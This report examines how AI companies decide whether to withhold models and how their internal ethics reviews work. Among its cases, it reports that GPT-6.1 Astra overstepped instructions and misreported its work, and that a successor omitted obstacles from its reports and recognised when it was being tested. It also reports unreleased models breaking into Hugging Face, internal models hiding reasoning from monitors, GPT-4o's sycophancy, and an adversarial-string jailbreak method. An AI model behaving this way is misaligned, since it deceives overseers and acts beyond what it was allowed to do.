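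The decision can also depend on what competitors release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weaker than it looks, since a company can meet it by being only slightly more careful than a reckless competitor.

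### GPT-2, a little at a time

Companies made release decisions before any of them had thresholds. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text it received, and held back the full version. It feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abuse. The company had no evidence of anyone doing so, only samples of fluent text and some reasonable guesses. It released the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it:

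| 2019 | Size released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Between stages of the release, OpenAI worked with outside researchers. A Cornell University survey found that people rated the full model's writing only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). OpenAI also built a detector that identified about 95% of the full model's output, and by November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

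In August, two recent Brown University graduates had already trained and published their own copy of the full model, using computing they estimated at $50,000. The Decoder quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought at the time that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because others could copy the work so easily, though it might set a precedent. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* judges in hindsight that the fear of misinformation was overblown.

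OpenAI's decision to withhold the model was defensible, because the company lost little by waiting nine months and could not have known in February how people would use it. The weakness of the decision was that others could rebuild the model cheaply, so the delay could never have been much longer.

### AlphaFold, Imagen and LaMDA

DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, had an obvious benefit in helping people design drugs and an uncertain danger in that it might help someone study a toxin. Before releasing it, DeepMind consulted more than 30 experts in biology, security, ethics and safety about how to share it with the most benefit and the least risk. In July 2021 it published the code and put about 350,000 predicted structures in a free database, each with a confidence score. A year later the database had more than 200 million. Biologists around the world adopted AlphaFold,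 and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

The consultation didn't stop the release, but it gave DeepMind better grounds for an irreversible decision than its own staff could have provided. Making a weapon from a protein takes much more than knowing its shape, and a biosecurity specialist can judge how much more.

Google at first withheld Imagen, the image generator whose biases and potential for deepfakes had worried its reviewers. Its researchers published a paper on the model in May 2022 but did not release the code or a public demonstration. Part of the training data came from a collection of web images known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. That August the start-up Stability AI released a similar generator, Stable Diffusion, with open weights. Google let the public try a very limited version of Imagen in November and began offering the model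 to business customers in 2023.

The same thing happened to the chatbot model LaMDA, with higher stakes. Google first showed it in May 2021 and had put it through eleven reviews under its AI Principles by July 2022. The company gave that figure when it dismissed an engineer who believed the model was conscious. In August, Google let small groups try three narrow demonstrations, one of which kept the conversation on dogs.

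OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 Google opened Bard, a chatbot running on a lighter version of LaMDA, to the public. Two of LaMDA's creators had already left Google and founded Character.AI, which released its own chatbot. Parents later sued Character.AI over the deaths of teenagers.

Google's caution about chatbots looks better after those lawsuits than it did in early 2023, but its reasons were mixed. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff at a meeting in December 2022 that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Eleven reviews are evidence of effort, but they don't show an outsider what the reviewers found, or which finding would have had to change before Google could release the model.

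### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be far too agreeable. It praised bad ideas, encouraged people's anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

"Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy" (2025) describes what OpenAI knew before it released the update. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, so the testers had no measurements to support their impression. Management relied on the favourable test and user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

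Part of the cause was that the update had been trained with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. A trial that asks users whether they like the model is a poor check because it measures much the same approval that the training rewarded.

No capability threshold would have caught this, since flattering people isn't a hacking or weapons ability. OpenAI's remedy was to let behaviour problems block a launch even without quantitative evidence, and to give more weight to people who test the model by hand. That seems right, although a vague worry is hard for a review body to assess and burdens the team whose launch has to wait. A workable compromise is to let an unexplained worry delay a launch for a few days while somebody builds a test for it.

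### Claude Mythos Preview

By 2026 the evidence of danger was much stronger than for GPT-2. A draft announcement that leaked in March described Anthropic's new model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Fortune (2026) quotes the resulting plan to give defenders early access so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had anything similar.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available, citing the large increase in its abilities. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could search their own software and open-source systems for flaws. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic gave $100 million in credits for this work.

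Anthropic never expected to keep these abilities out of the world. It estimated that other companies would match them in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra came out just under five months later. The decision should therefore be judged by what defenders did with a few months' start, and ideally by how many serious flaws they repaired before other such models arrived. The case for waiting was much better than it had been for GPT-2, because nobody could rebuild Mythos for $50,000 and defenders could use the delay to repair flaws.

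In June Anthropic announced plans to offer Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class of models. A government can also propose restricting access to a model. That same month the US government asked OpenAI to limit its next release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 because the model overstepped its instructions and misreported its work. It was worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects. The model sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

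GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on earlier models by being less lazy. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. For example, an agent updating the prices on a shop's website might find that its password no longer works. It can stop and ask, which users find annoying, or it can look for another way in. Training that rewards finished work favours looking for another way in.

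OpenAI dropped the release but kept the underlying model. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it planned to look for the root cause of the deception and then train the model further, rewarding the right behaviour. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault. He also wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

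Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. Its safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

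One of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 from release was in honest reporting, and its successor was still somewhat worse in this respect than the model before it. OpenAI's bar for release may lie between GPT-6.1 and its successor, but outsiders can't tell, because the company's September statements described the faults without giving a passing score.

### Caution, publicity or business

Gizmodo suggested that AI companies might talk up a model's dangers to advertise its power, and considered whether Anthropic had leaked the news of Mythos on purpose. It concluded that the leak was probably real, since Anthropic leaked some of its own source code soon afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a strong motive to exaggerate, because they were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince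 investors of their growth and governments of their caution at the same time. Calling a model too powerful to sell helps with both, since it suggests to investors that the technology is advancing and to governments that the company is careful.

Companies can also cite safety when their motives are commercial. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason. In 2024, DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website with daily limits, and acknowledged that it wanted to protect the drug discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind released the code for academic use that November.

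Few companies are so candid, so an outsider has to look at details such as the kind of fault reported. Saying a model is too good at hacking makes its developer look good, so the publicity theory fits Mythos better than GPT-6.1 Astra, whose reported fault was lying about its work. But an agent that misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held Astra back for commercial reasons alone. According to thezvi, Altman attributed the decision to the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users.

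Another sign is whether people with nothing to gain can check the claim. Forty organisations have access to Mythos and can test whether it breaks software, which a bluffing company would be foolish to allow. But they were partners receiving free credits, so their praise is weaker evidence than a hostile expert's would be.

How a company lifts a restriction on a model is often better evidence of its motives than how it imposed the restriction. If the company names the condition for release in advance and then waits until it is met, safety was probably the reason. Google opened Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests it was responding to competition.

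Withholding a dangerous model protects the public equally well whether the company's reasons are selfish or good, so its motives don't settle whether the decision was right. Motives matter mainly for predicting what the company will do next time, when caution might conflict with its interests.

### Findings that others could misuse

A company that withholds a model may still want to publish what it learned, but publishing a paper is as irreversible as releasing open weights. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery" that they had taken a model designed to avoid toxic molecules and made it search for them instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. They published the result as a warning but withheld the list of molecules.

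This middle course makes sense when the finding warns people about a danger and the method would show someone how to cause it. It still carries some risk, because knowing that something works saves an imitator a lot of wasted effort. In this case, anyone who read the paper could understand the basic trick, which was to reverse a single preference.

By long-standing custom in computer security, someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, waits (Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days) and then publishes. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) that AI researchers shouldn't simply copy this. Publication helps defenders most when they can fix the problem and spread the fix quickly, as a software company can with a patch. No comparable fix would stop people from believing a faked voice.

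In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found a way to generate odd-looking strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. They told the affected companies before publishing the method and its code. The companies could block those particular strings but could not fix the general weakness. Publishing was still defensible, because chatbots at the time could do limited damage and other researchers needed to know that the safeguards were fragile. Deciding whether to publish the same findings about a model with Critical hacking abilities would be much harder.

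A reviewer should ask whether attackers would soon discover the finding anyway, whether defenders can act on it, and how much of its value would remain if the paper left out the method. If defenders can act but need time, delaying publication is better than never publishing. If nobody can do anything about the danger and few people are likely to discover it, the company should probably tell the relevant authorities and not publish the paper.

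### Keeping a model inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

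Some models are already used only inside the company that built them. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, but which it had no plans to release. Anthropic may not have withheld the model on ethical grounds, since it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

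Restricting a model to internal use protects against some dangers better than others. It keeps the model away from criminals who would otherwise subscribe to it, unless someone steals it. It does much less about a model that misbehaves by itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased, and Mills's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Staff may also give an internal model access to the company's own code and research, which no customer would get. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

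A model used only inside the company also gets less outside scrutiny. Millions of users noticed within days that the GPT-4o update flattered them. A few thousand employees might not notice a subtler fault, and those who did would have to complain to their employer.

An unreleased model can also give its developer power that others lack. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Everyone can read a proof, but a company could also use such a model to find flaws in other people's software or to build its next model faster than anyone else can. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this. It requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High hacking ability before large-scale internal use. For a model with High ability in AI research, it lists only security controls,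 which protect the model from theft but don't limit what the company itself does with it.

Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports a proposal to offer outsiders narrow products for business, science and mathematics instead of the whole model. This would spread the benefits more widely, but the company would still decide who gets what, as it does with restricted access. The article also reports researchers' warning that internal testing and use carry risks too.

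The Tennessee Holler, a news site that IBTimes UK cites in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, asked why companies should keep power and funding for models they consider too dangerous to release. If the danger comes from customers, the companies can fairly answer that their own staff would use the model more safely, and outside evaluators could confirm this. But limiting access to staff doesn't remove the danger if nobody can control the model, and in that case the employees who want to stop training such models have the more consistent position.

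## Why companies rarely refuse

Google has published more about its ethics reviews than most companies, and the figures suggest that its reviewers seldom turned a project down. In the first six months, it carried out more than 100 reviews and said it held off in "a small number" of cases. Even if that number was ten, about nine projects in ten went ahead in some form. In 2022 the central team did hundreds of reviews, and Google reported that most ended in approval as long as the project team adopted the reviewers' suggestions. Google said the total more than doubled in 2023, to over 500.

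The 2022 account lists three possible outcomes of a product team's review: approval, approval with recommendations, or "more holistic rework". Refusal isn't on the list, although Google's outline of the process lets reviewers decide not to pursue an application. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers were lax, because they may have raised problems early enough for teams to fix them before approval. University ethics boards also reject very few studies outright, because they usually send weak ones back for changes.

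Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes some refusals, many of them in lending. Staff had worried since 2017 that credit software could be unfair. One Google Cloud committee decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed the decision in 2020, while another turned down many of the custom systems that customers wanted. Because a single concern about biased data led to many refusals, counting them exaggerates how many kinds of project Google rejected.

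### Refusals that nobody counts

The number of recorded refusals can also fall when a company becomes stricter. After Google Cloud told staff to skip all deals about creditworthiness, salespeople who knew the policy had no reason to submit them for review. Google was then refusing more lending work than before, but its reviewers probably recorded fewer refusals.

The same thing happens without a policy when staff can guess the answer. Imagine that a company's employees think of 600 projects in a year, quietly drop 80 because they expect reviewers to object, and submit the other 520. The reviewers refuse 10. The refusal rate is about 2%, but ethical objections stopped 90 projects, or 15% of the original 600. At a second company, employees submit all 600 and the reviewers refuse 12. The refusal rate is also 2%, so an outsider who sees only the rates can't tell that objections stopped far more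 projects at the first company. Staff who expect a refusal may also avoid the review and build the project anyway, which the rate doesn't show either.

Other refusals go unrecorded because the company gives a different reason. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025, and found 91 systems that an organisation had abandoned. Ethical concerns were part of the reason in 81 cases, or 89%, but in their own survey the figure was 3 out of 17, or 18%.

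The difference comes largely from how cases get into each collection. Most systems in the database had already upset somebody, and organisations had abandoned 85% of the 91 after putting them into use and only 5% at the proposal stage. The survey asked people in the industry about projects that mostly ended without any publicity. It had 28 usable responses, so its 18% could easily be far from the true figure. But it suggests that anyone who relies on news reports will overestimate how often ethical concerns end projects. The survey may underestimate this, since an engineer with both a moral and a technical objection will probably take the technical one to a manager.

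One of Chappidi and Singh's examples shows how easily a later account can omit an ethical reason for withdrawing an AI system. In March 2023 Stanford researchers took down the public demonstration of Alpaca, a language model that sometimes produced misinformation. Chappidi and Singh write that the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it, but the spokesperson's statement to The Register also mentioned "the inadequacies of our content filters".

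Managers who turn down a project have reasons to cite a lack of budget rather than ethics. Refusing on ethical grounds implies that the customer's plan is wrong and invites questions about similar products the company still sells, while a budget explanation rarely starts an argument.

### Who pays for a refusal, and who pays for the harm

A company that refuses a project gives up profit that it can estimate fairly well, while the harm it prevents would mostly have fallen on other people. Suppose a product would earn its maker $50 million and do $80 million of harm to people who never bought it. Society would be $30 million better off without it. But if the company expects courts and regulators to make it pay for only a tenth of the harm, it expects to pay $8 million and keep $42 million. Refusing is more profitable only if the company expects to pay for more than 62.5% of the harm.

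Few companies expect to pay for all the harm their AI projects cause. Someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that software made the decision, let alone who built it. Other harms are spread so thinly over so many people that none of them would bother to sue. Pollution poses the same problem, and governments deal with it through liability, taxes and rules. Where the law does none of this for AI, a review body has to argue for outsiders' interests inside a company whose accounts leave out the harm to them.

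Competition makes it more expensive for a company to refuse or delay a project. If a company delays a chatbot for three months, and in that time a rival signs up a million customers who pay $20 a month and stay for two years, the delay could cost $480 million in sales. A rival's launch can change this figure overnight without changing the risk. A company that is close behind then has a reason to cut its precautions, as race models predict. Google's rush to release Bard after ChatGPT appeared is probably an example.

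Hurrying can also cost a company money. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual mistake. Investors may have been reacting to the mistake or to the impression that Google was behind its competitors, and the second reaction would have encouraged Google to hurry more.

### Staff earn promotion by launching products

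Even if a company's leaders want to turn down bad projects, the employees who would have to suggest doing so may be worse off for speaking up. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, who decide what a software team works on and when a product is ready to launch, in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs, mainly in the United States and Britain.

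One interviewee couldn't get a promotion without launching the product, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager in that position who cancels a product after a year's work gets no credit for that year at the next performance review. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what that would look like.

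About 80% of the respondents had taken at least one responsible step, but they mostly chose the less demanding ones. About 47% had acted to protect privacy, while 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had attacked a system to find its faults. The survey's eight practices did not include delaying or cancelling a product, so the results don't show how often anyone did.

Company rules were strongly associated with the expensive steps. Smith and colleagues found that the odds of a respondent having done adversarial testing (attacking a system to find faults) were 14 times as high where the company had a policy on generative AI. They report this as 14 times as likely, which overstates the difference. If 5% of people without such a policy do the testing, odds 14 times as high correspond to about 43%, or roughly nine times as many. That is still a large difference, but the policy itself may explain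 only part of it, since companies that care about security probably both write policies and run tests.

The interviews also suggest why nobody feels responsible for stopping a project. Earlier studies found that engineers and ethics staff thought product managers made the decision, but the product managers thought it belonged to senior management or a specialist team. One assumed his colleagues had already approved the tool as responsible because so many teams were involved before a launch. If everyone assumes this, a project can be released without anyone asking whether it should exist.

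Google paid for this research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the interview invitation. Many of the survey's respondents work in manufacturing, retail or finance and use AI that someone else built. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary companies than about the few that train the most capable models.

### Reviewers who can only persuade

Ethics staff who lack authority depend on the goodwill of the teams they are supposed to check. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI. Their companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly and happy to help, as long as helping didn't delay the launch.

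A reviewer in this position has to be careful not to bother engineers too often. One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Kate, almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. This is sensible when the ethical fix also improves the product, as when a face detector starts to work on dark skin. But it gives her no argument against a product that works perfectly but shouldn't exist. Several interviewees remembered cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature.

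The evidence companies demand also favours launching. An intern at a company that earned its money from users' attention had to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw any while he was there, partly because the company hadn't collected the necessary data. The team that wanted growth could point to a number that went up every week. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations are especially hard on a reviewer whose only power is that people know and like her.

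Someone senior could settle these disputes, but few seem to want to. A former ethics worker said sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Another interviewee, Dave, left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel its product, and he lacked the seniority or protection to do that safely. Interviewees also thought speaking up was riskier for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

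Many of the more than 150 people invited to the interviews declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who talked may have been unusually frustrated, or lawyers may have told the most frustrated people to keep quiet. The interviews are therefore much better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports that some interviewees proposed a bonus for teams that make a product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. A company that already pays people to launch products would then also pay them to cancel bad ones. A team could abuse the bonus by starting a hopeless project just to cancel it, but the company could limit this by paying only when the review body agrees that the project had looked worthwhile at the start.

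Google Cloud gave its reviewers more power than most of these interviewees had. Four senior executives judged custom deals, and all four had to agree on every decision. One objector could therefore block approval at that level, but disagreements went to more senior people, so the objector could only delay a deal.

### A careful process that people ignored

Giving staff good forms and training doesn't solve the problem either. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings at one technology organisation in 2023 and interviewed five people there. The organisation wanted its staff to practise responsible AI (RAI), and a governance team had written templates and training, coached the data scientists and checked on their progress.

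The data scientists mostly ignored responsible AI. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, the subject came up once, in passing. One developer said she would use the risk templates only if somebody made her. Another team filled them in after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, they were immediately told that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". Nahar and colleagues suspect that people had heard so much about race and gender that they saw no problem in a project that involved neither.

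They then tried to get participants' attention with short, surprising stories about harm from each participant's own system. In one example, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repair, until a disabled employee gets stuck in it. In a test with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found more kinds of harm. This is a promising way to improve a review form, but it doesn't show that anyone would cancel a project, and employees who find more harms still have the same launch date.

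*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI work. Review teams had too few people and too little time, and leaders often pushed back when the teams' work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies finding time for responsible AI.

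The same review found progress. Before 2022, developers who tested a system for bias often did so on their own initiative. Since 2023, more companies have had set procedures, specialist jobs and tools for this work, and a few have counted good documentation towards employees' performance targets. Most of these measures help people improve a system the company has already decided to build. Deng and colleagues note that existing tools focus on what a finished model produces and offer much less help with early choices, such as what problem to work on.

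Only nine of the studies in the review included participants from Asia, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review covers studies published up to August 2025, so it can't show how companies have behaved in 2026. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which could give them a reason to emphasize progress, though they report many failures.

### Employees' shares and directors' duties

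Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, and the people who review projects usually own shares too, so a refusal can cost both groups money. A product manager with $2 million in shares loses $60,000 if a cancelled launch lowers the price by 3%.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is a possible example. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. His dismissal had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. But many of them were also loyal to Altman, and the board had explained itself badly, so nobody can say how much the shares mattered. Owning shares doesn't always stop employees from objecting. Google pays many of its employees partly in stock, and thousands of them still asked it to give up Project Maven.

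The law leaves directors much more choice than executives sometimes claim when they say that directors must maximise profit. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company's benefit and not their own. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors have done both, and don't ask whether a decision was wise.

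A baseball case shows how much freedom directors have to turn down profit. The president of the Chicago Cubs refused to install floodlights, although other teams earned more by playing at night. A shareholder sued, claiming that the president thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court dismissed the case because the shareholder hadn't shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Directors who turn down a face scanner because it could bring lawsuits, drive away engineers and damage the company's name have a stronger legal defence than the Cubs' president did.

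A board's discretion to refuse a project has limits. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's controlling shareholders had adopted to protect the site's culture. The court objected that they were openly pursuing something other than shareholder value. A board is therefore most at legal risk if it says that a refusal will never benefit shareholders and that it doesn't care. Boards have least discretion when they sell control of the company for cash, because they must then seek the best price. A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, has more freedom because its directors must balance profit against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

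The law can push a board towards review. Three people died in 2015 after eating contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors because, on the facts he alleged, the board had made no real effort to monitor food safety. Directors of an AI company who never ask about the dangers of its main product could face a similar claim.

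Directors face more pressure from the shareholders who elect them and from their own pay than from the courts. A board can legally refuse almost any project, but shareholders can still vote its members out. Some AI companies have ownership structures meant to resist this pressure.

### Faster approvals and smaller review teams

Under these pressures, a company can weaken its reviews without announcing a change to its principles. Google did so within weeks of ChatGPT's release. TechForge (2023), summarising a New York Times report, describes alarm at the company and a series of strategy meetings to which chief executive Sundar Pichai invited founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin. A company presentation set out a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products sooner. Google also planned to let development teams conduct some reviews themselves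 and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

A fast track is reasonable for routine products, and Google's reviewers may well have been too slow. But ChatGPT's success was very little evidence about whether Google's own products were safe. At most, it showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. A competitor's success would be an odd reason for a company to change its level of acceptable risk if it had set that level by considering the people who could be harmed.

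In March 2023 Microsoft also laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles and had already shrunk from about 30 people to seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which handles formal cases, but lost some of the people who dealt with problems before they became cases.

In January 2024 Wired reported that Google was splitting up its Responsible Innovation team, whose head had just left that role. Some members moved to the trust and safety department, which mostly deals with abuse of Google's products. Google presented the change as a way to strengthen the work. Falling demand does not easily explain it, because the number of reviews had more than doubled the year before. Spreading reviewers around a company can bring them closer to the products, but it can also leave each of them alone with a team that wants to launch.

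Meta has gone further towards removing people from the process. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's reviews of privacy and other risks. Until then, human reviewers had to approve most changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before launch. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated issues. But the documents discussed automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young users.

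Automatically sorting easy cases makes sense for a company that changes its products constantly, but the system has only the information the product team enters. If it decides 900 of 1,000 cases a year and wrongly approves 2% of those 900, 18 harmful changes go out without human review. Human reviewers also make mistakes, perhaps more of them, but even an inattentive one can notice something the questionnaire didn't cover.

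### What pushes companies towards refusing

Companies do sometimes refuse, and they seem most likely to when an ethical objection coincides with another reason to stop. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people sought support for responsible AI by appealing to the company's reputation, customer demand or legal requirements. Arguments about legal risk worked particularly well at companies that already had strong legal departments. According to several of the studies, when staff argue from profit, the company tends to do only enough to look good. That concern is fair, but a reviewer under a tight deadline will probably use whatever argument works.

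In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would let a person direct a swarm of drones by voice. Google entered and later pulled out. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but the withdrawal reportedly followed an internal ethics review. Google had removed weapons from its list of forbidden applications the year before, so its published principles no longer clearly ruled out the contest.

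Google can't have been short of money, since its parent company had sales of more than $400 billion in 2025 and the whole prize was worth a little over two hours' revenue. Google may have been short of engineers with the right skills who were willing to do the work, because many of its staff have objected to military projects since Maven. In that case, the official reason and the ethical one overlap. The small prize also made this project easy to refuse, and the same reviewers might have failed to stop a contract worth billions.

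The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic that year shows why a supplier might not want to mention ethics. Citing a lack of resources offends nobody and leaves Google free to bid for the next military contract. But the next review body cannot use that explanation as a precedent, and a researcher relying on the official statement would have to classify the withdrawal as a shortage of resources.

OpenAI's plan for an erotic chatbot drew objections from more groups. In October 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT would offer erotica to age-verified adults from that December. OpenAI postponed the feature more than once, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Some staff and investors had objected, and outside advisers worried that users would become emotionally dependent on it. OpenAI was also dropping side projects to concentrate on its main products.

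The erotic version of ChatGPT also had a practical problem. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had reportedly mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, and at that rate 120,000 of every million minors who used ChatGPT could have reached it. An ethics committee, a lawyer or anyone who had to answer reporters' questions about the product could have rejected it on that figure alone.

The decision denied adults a feature that would have been harmless to most of those who wanted it, and Altman had argued that the company should treat adults as adults. It also probably kept few people away from such chatbots, since Elon Musk's xAI already offered a flirtatious animated companion.

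OpenAI's next steps should give some idea of which reason mattered most. The product could return once the age check works, if that was the main problem, or once engineers are free, even with no better check, if the company was mainly short of time. OpenAI also said it wanted more research on the long-term effects of such conversations, and if it meant this, the research would take years. Investors thought the product would earn too little to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation, and they were harder to ignore than an ethics reviewer because the company needed their money.

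## Making a refusal last and letting outsiders check it

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted a little under seven years. The company published it in June 2018, after the protests over Project Maven. On 4 February 2025 it replaced its AI Principles with a shorter set that has no list of forbidden applications.

| Subject | What Google wrote in 2018 | What it wrote in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
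| Weapons | It would not build technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | Nothing |
| Surveillance | It would not build technologies for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Nothing |
| Human rights | It would not build technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | It would use oversight and due diligence "to align with user goals, social responsibility" and the same principles of law and human rights |
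| Overall harm | Where there was a material risk, it would go ahead only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | It would assess whether the benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks" |

Google still weighs a project's benefits against its risks, but it has dropped its commitment to refuse certain purposes whatever their benefits. A reviewer who objects to a weapons project now has to argue that the harm is too great, while the sales team can put a figure on the benefit.

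Google gave its reasons in a post, *Responsible AI*. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. It also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should win this competition and companies should help them build AI that "supports national security".

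The point about general-purpose technology has some merit. The old entry on weapons depended on a technology's principal purpose, and a model like Google's Gemini doesn't have one, so Google could arguably have sold Gemini to the Pentagon without breaking its promise. But that is a reason to rewrite the entry to cover uses, and Google deleted it instead. The appeal to competition is the replaceability argument applied to countries instead of companies, and it would justify almost any military contract.

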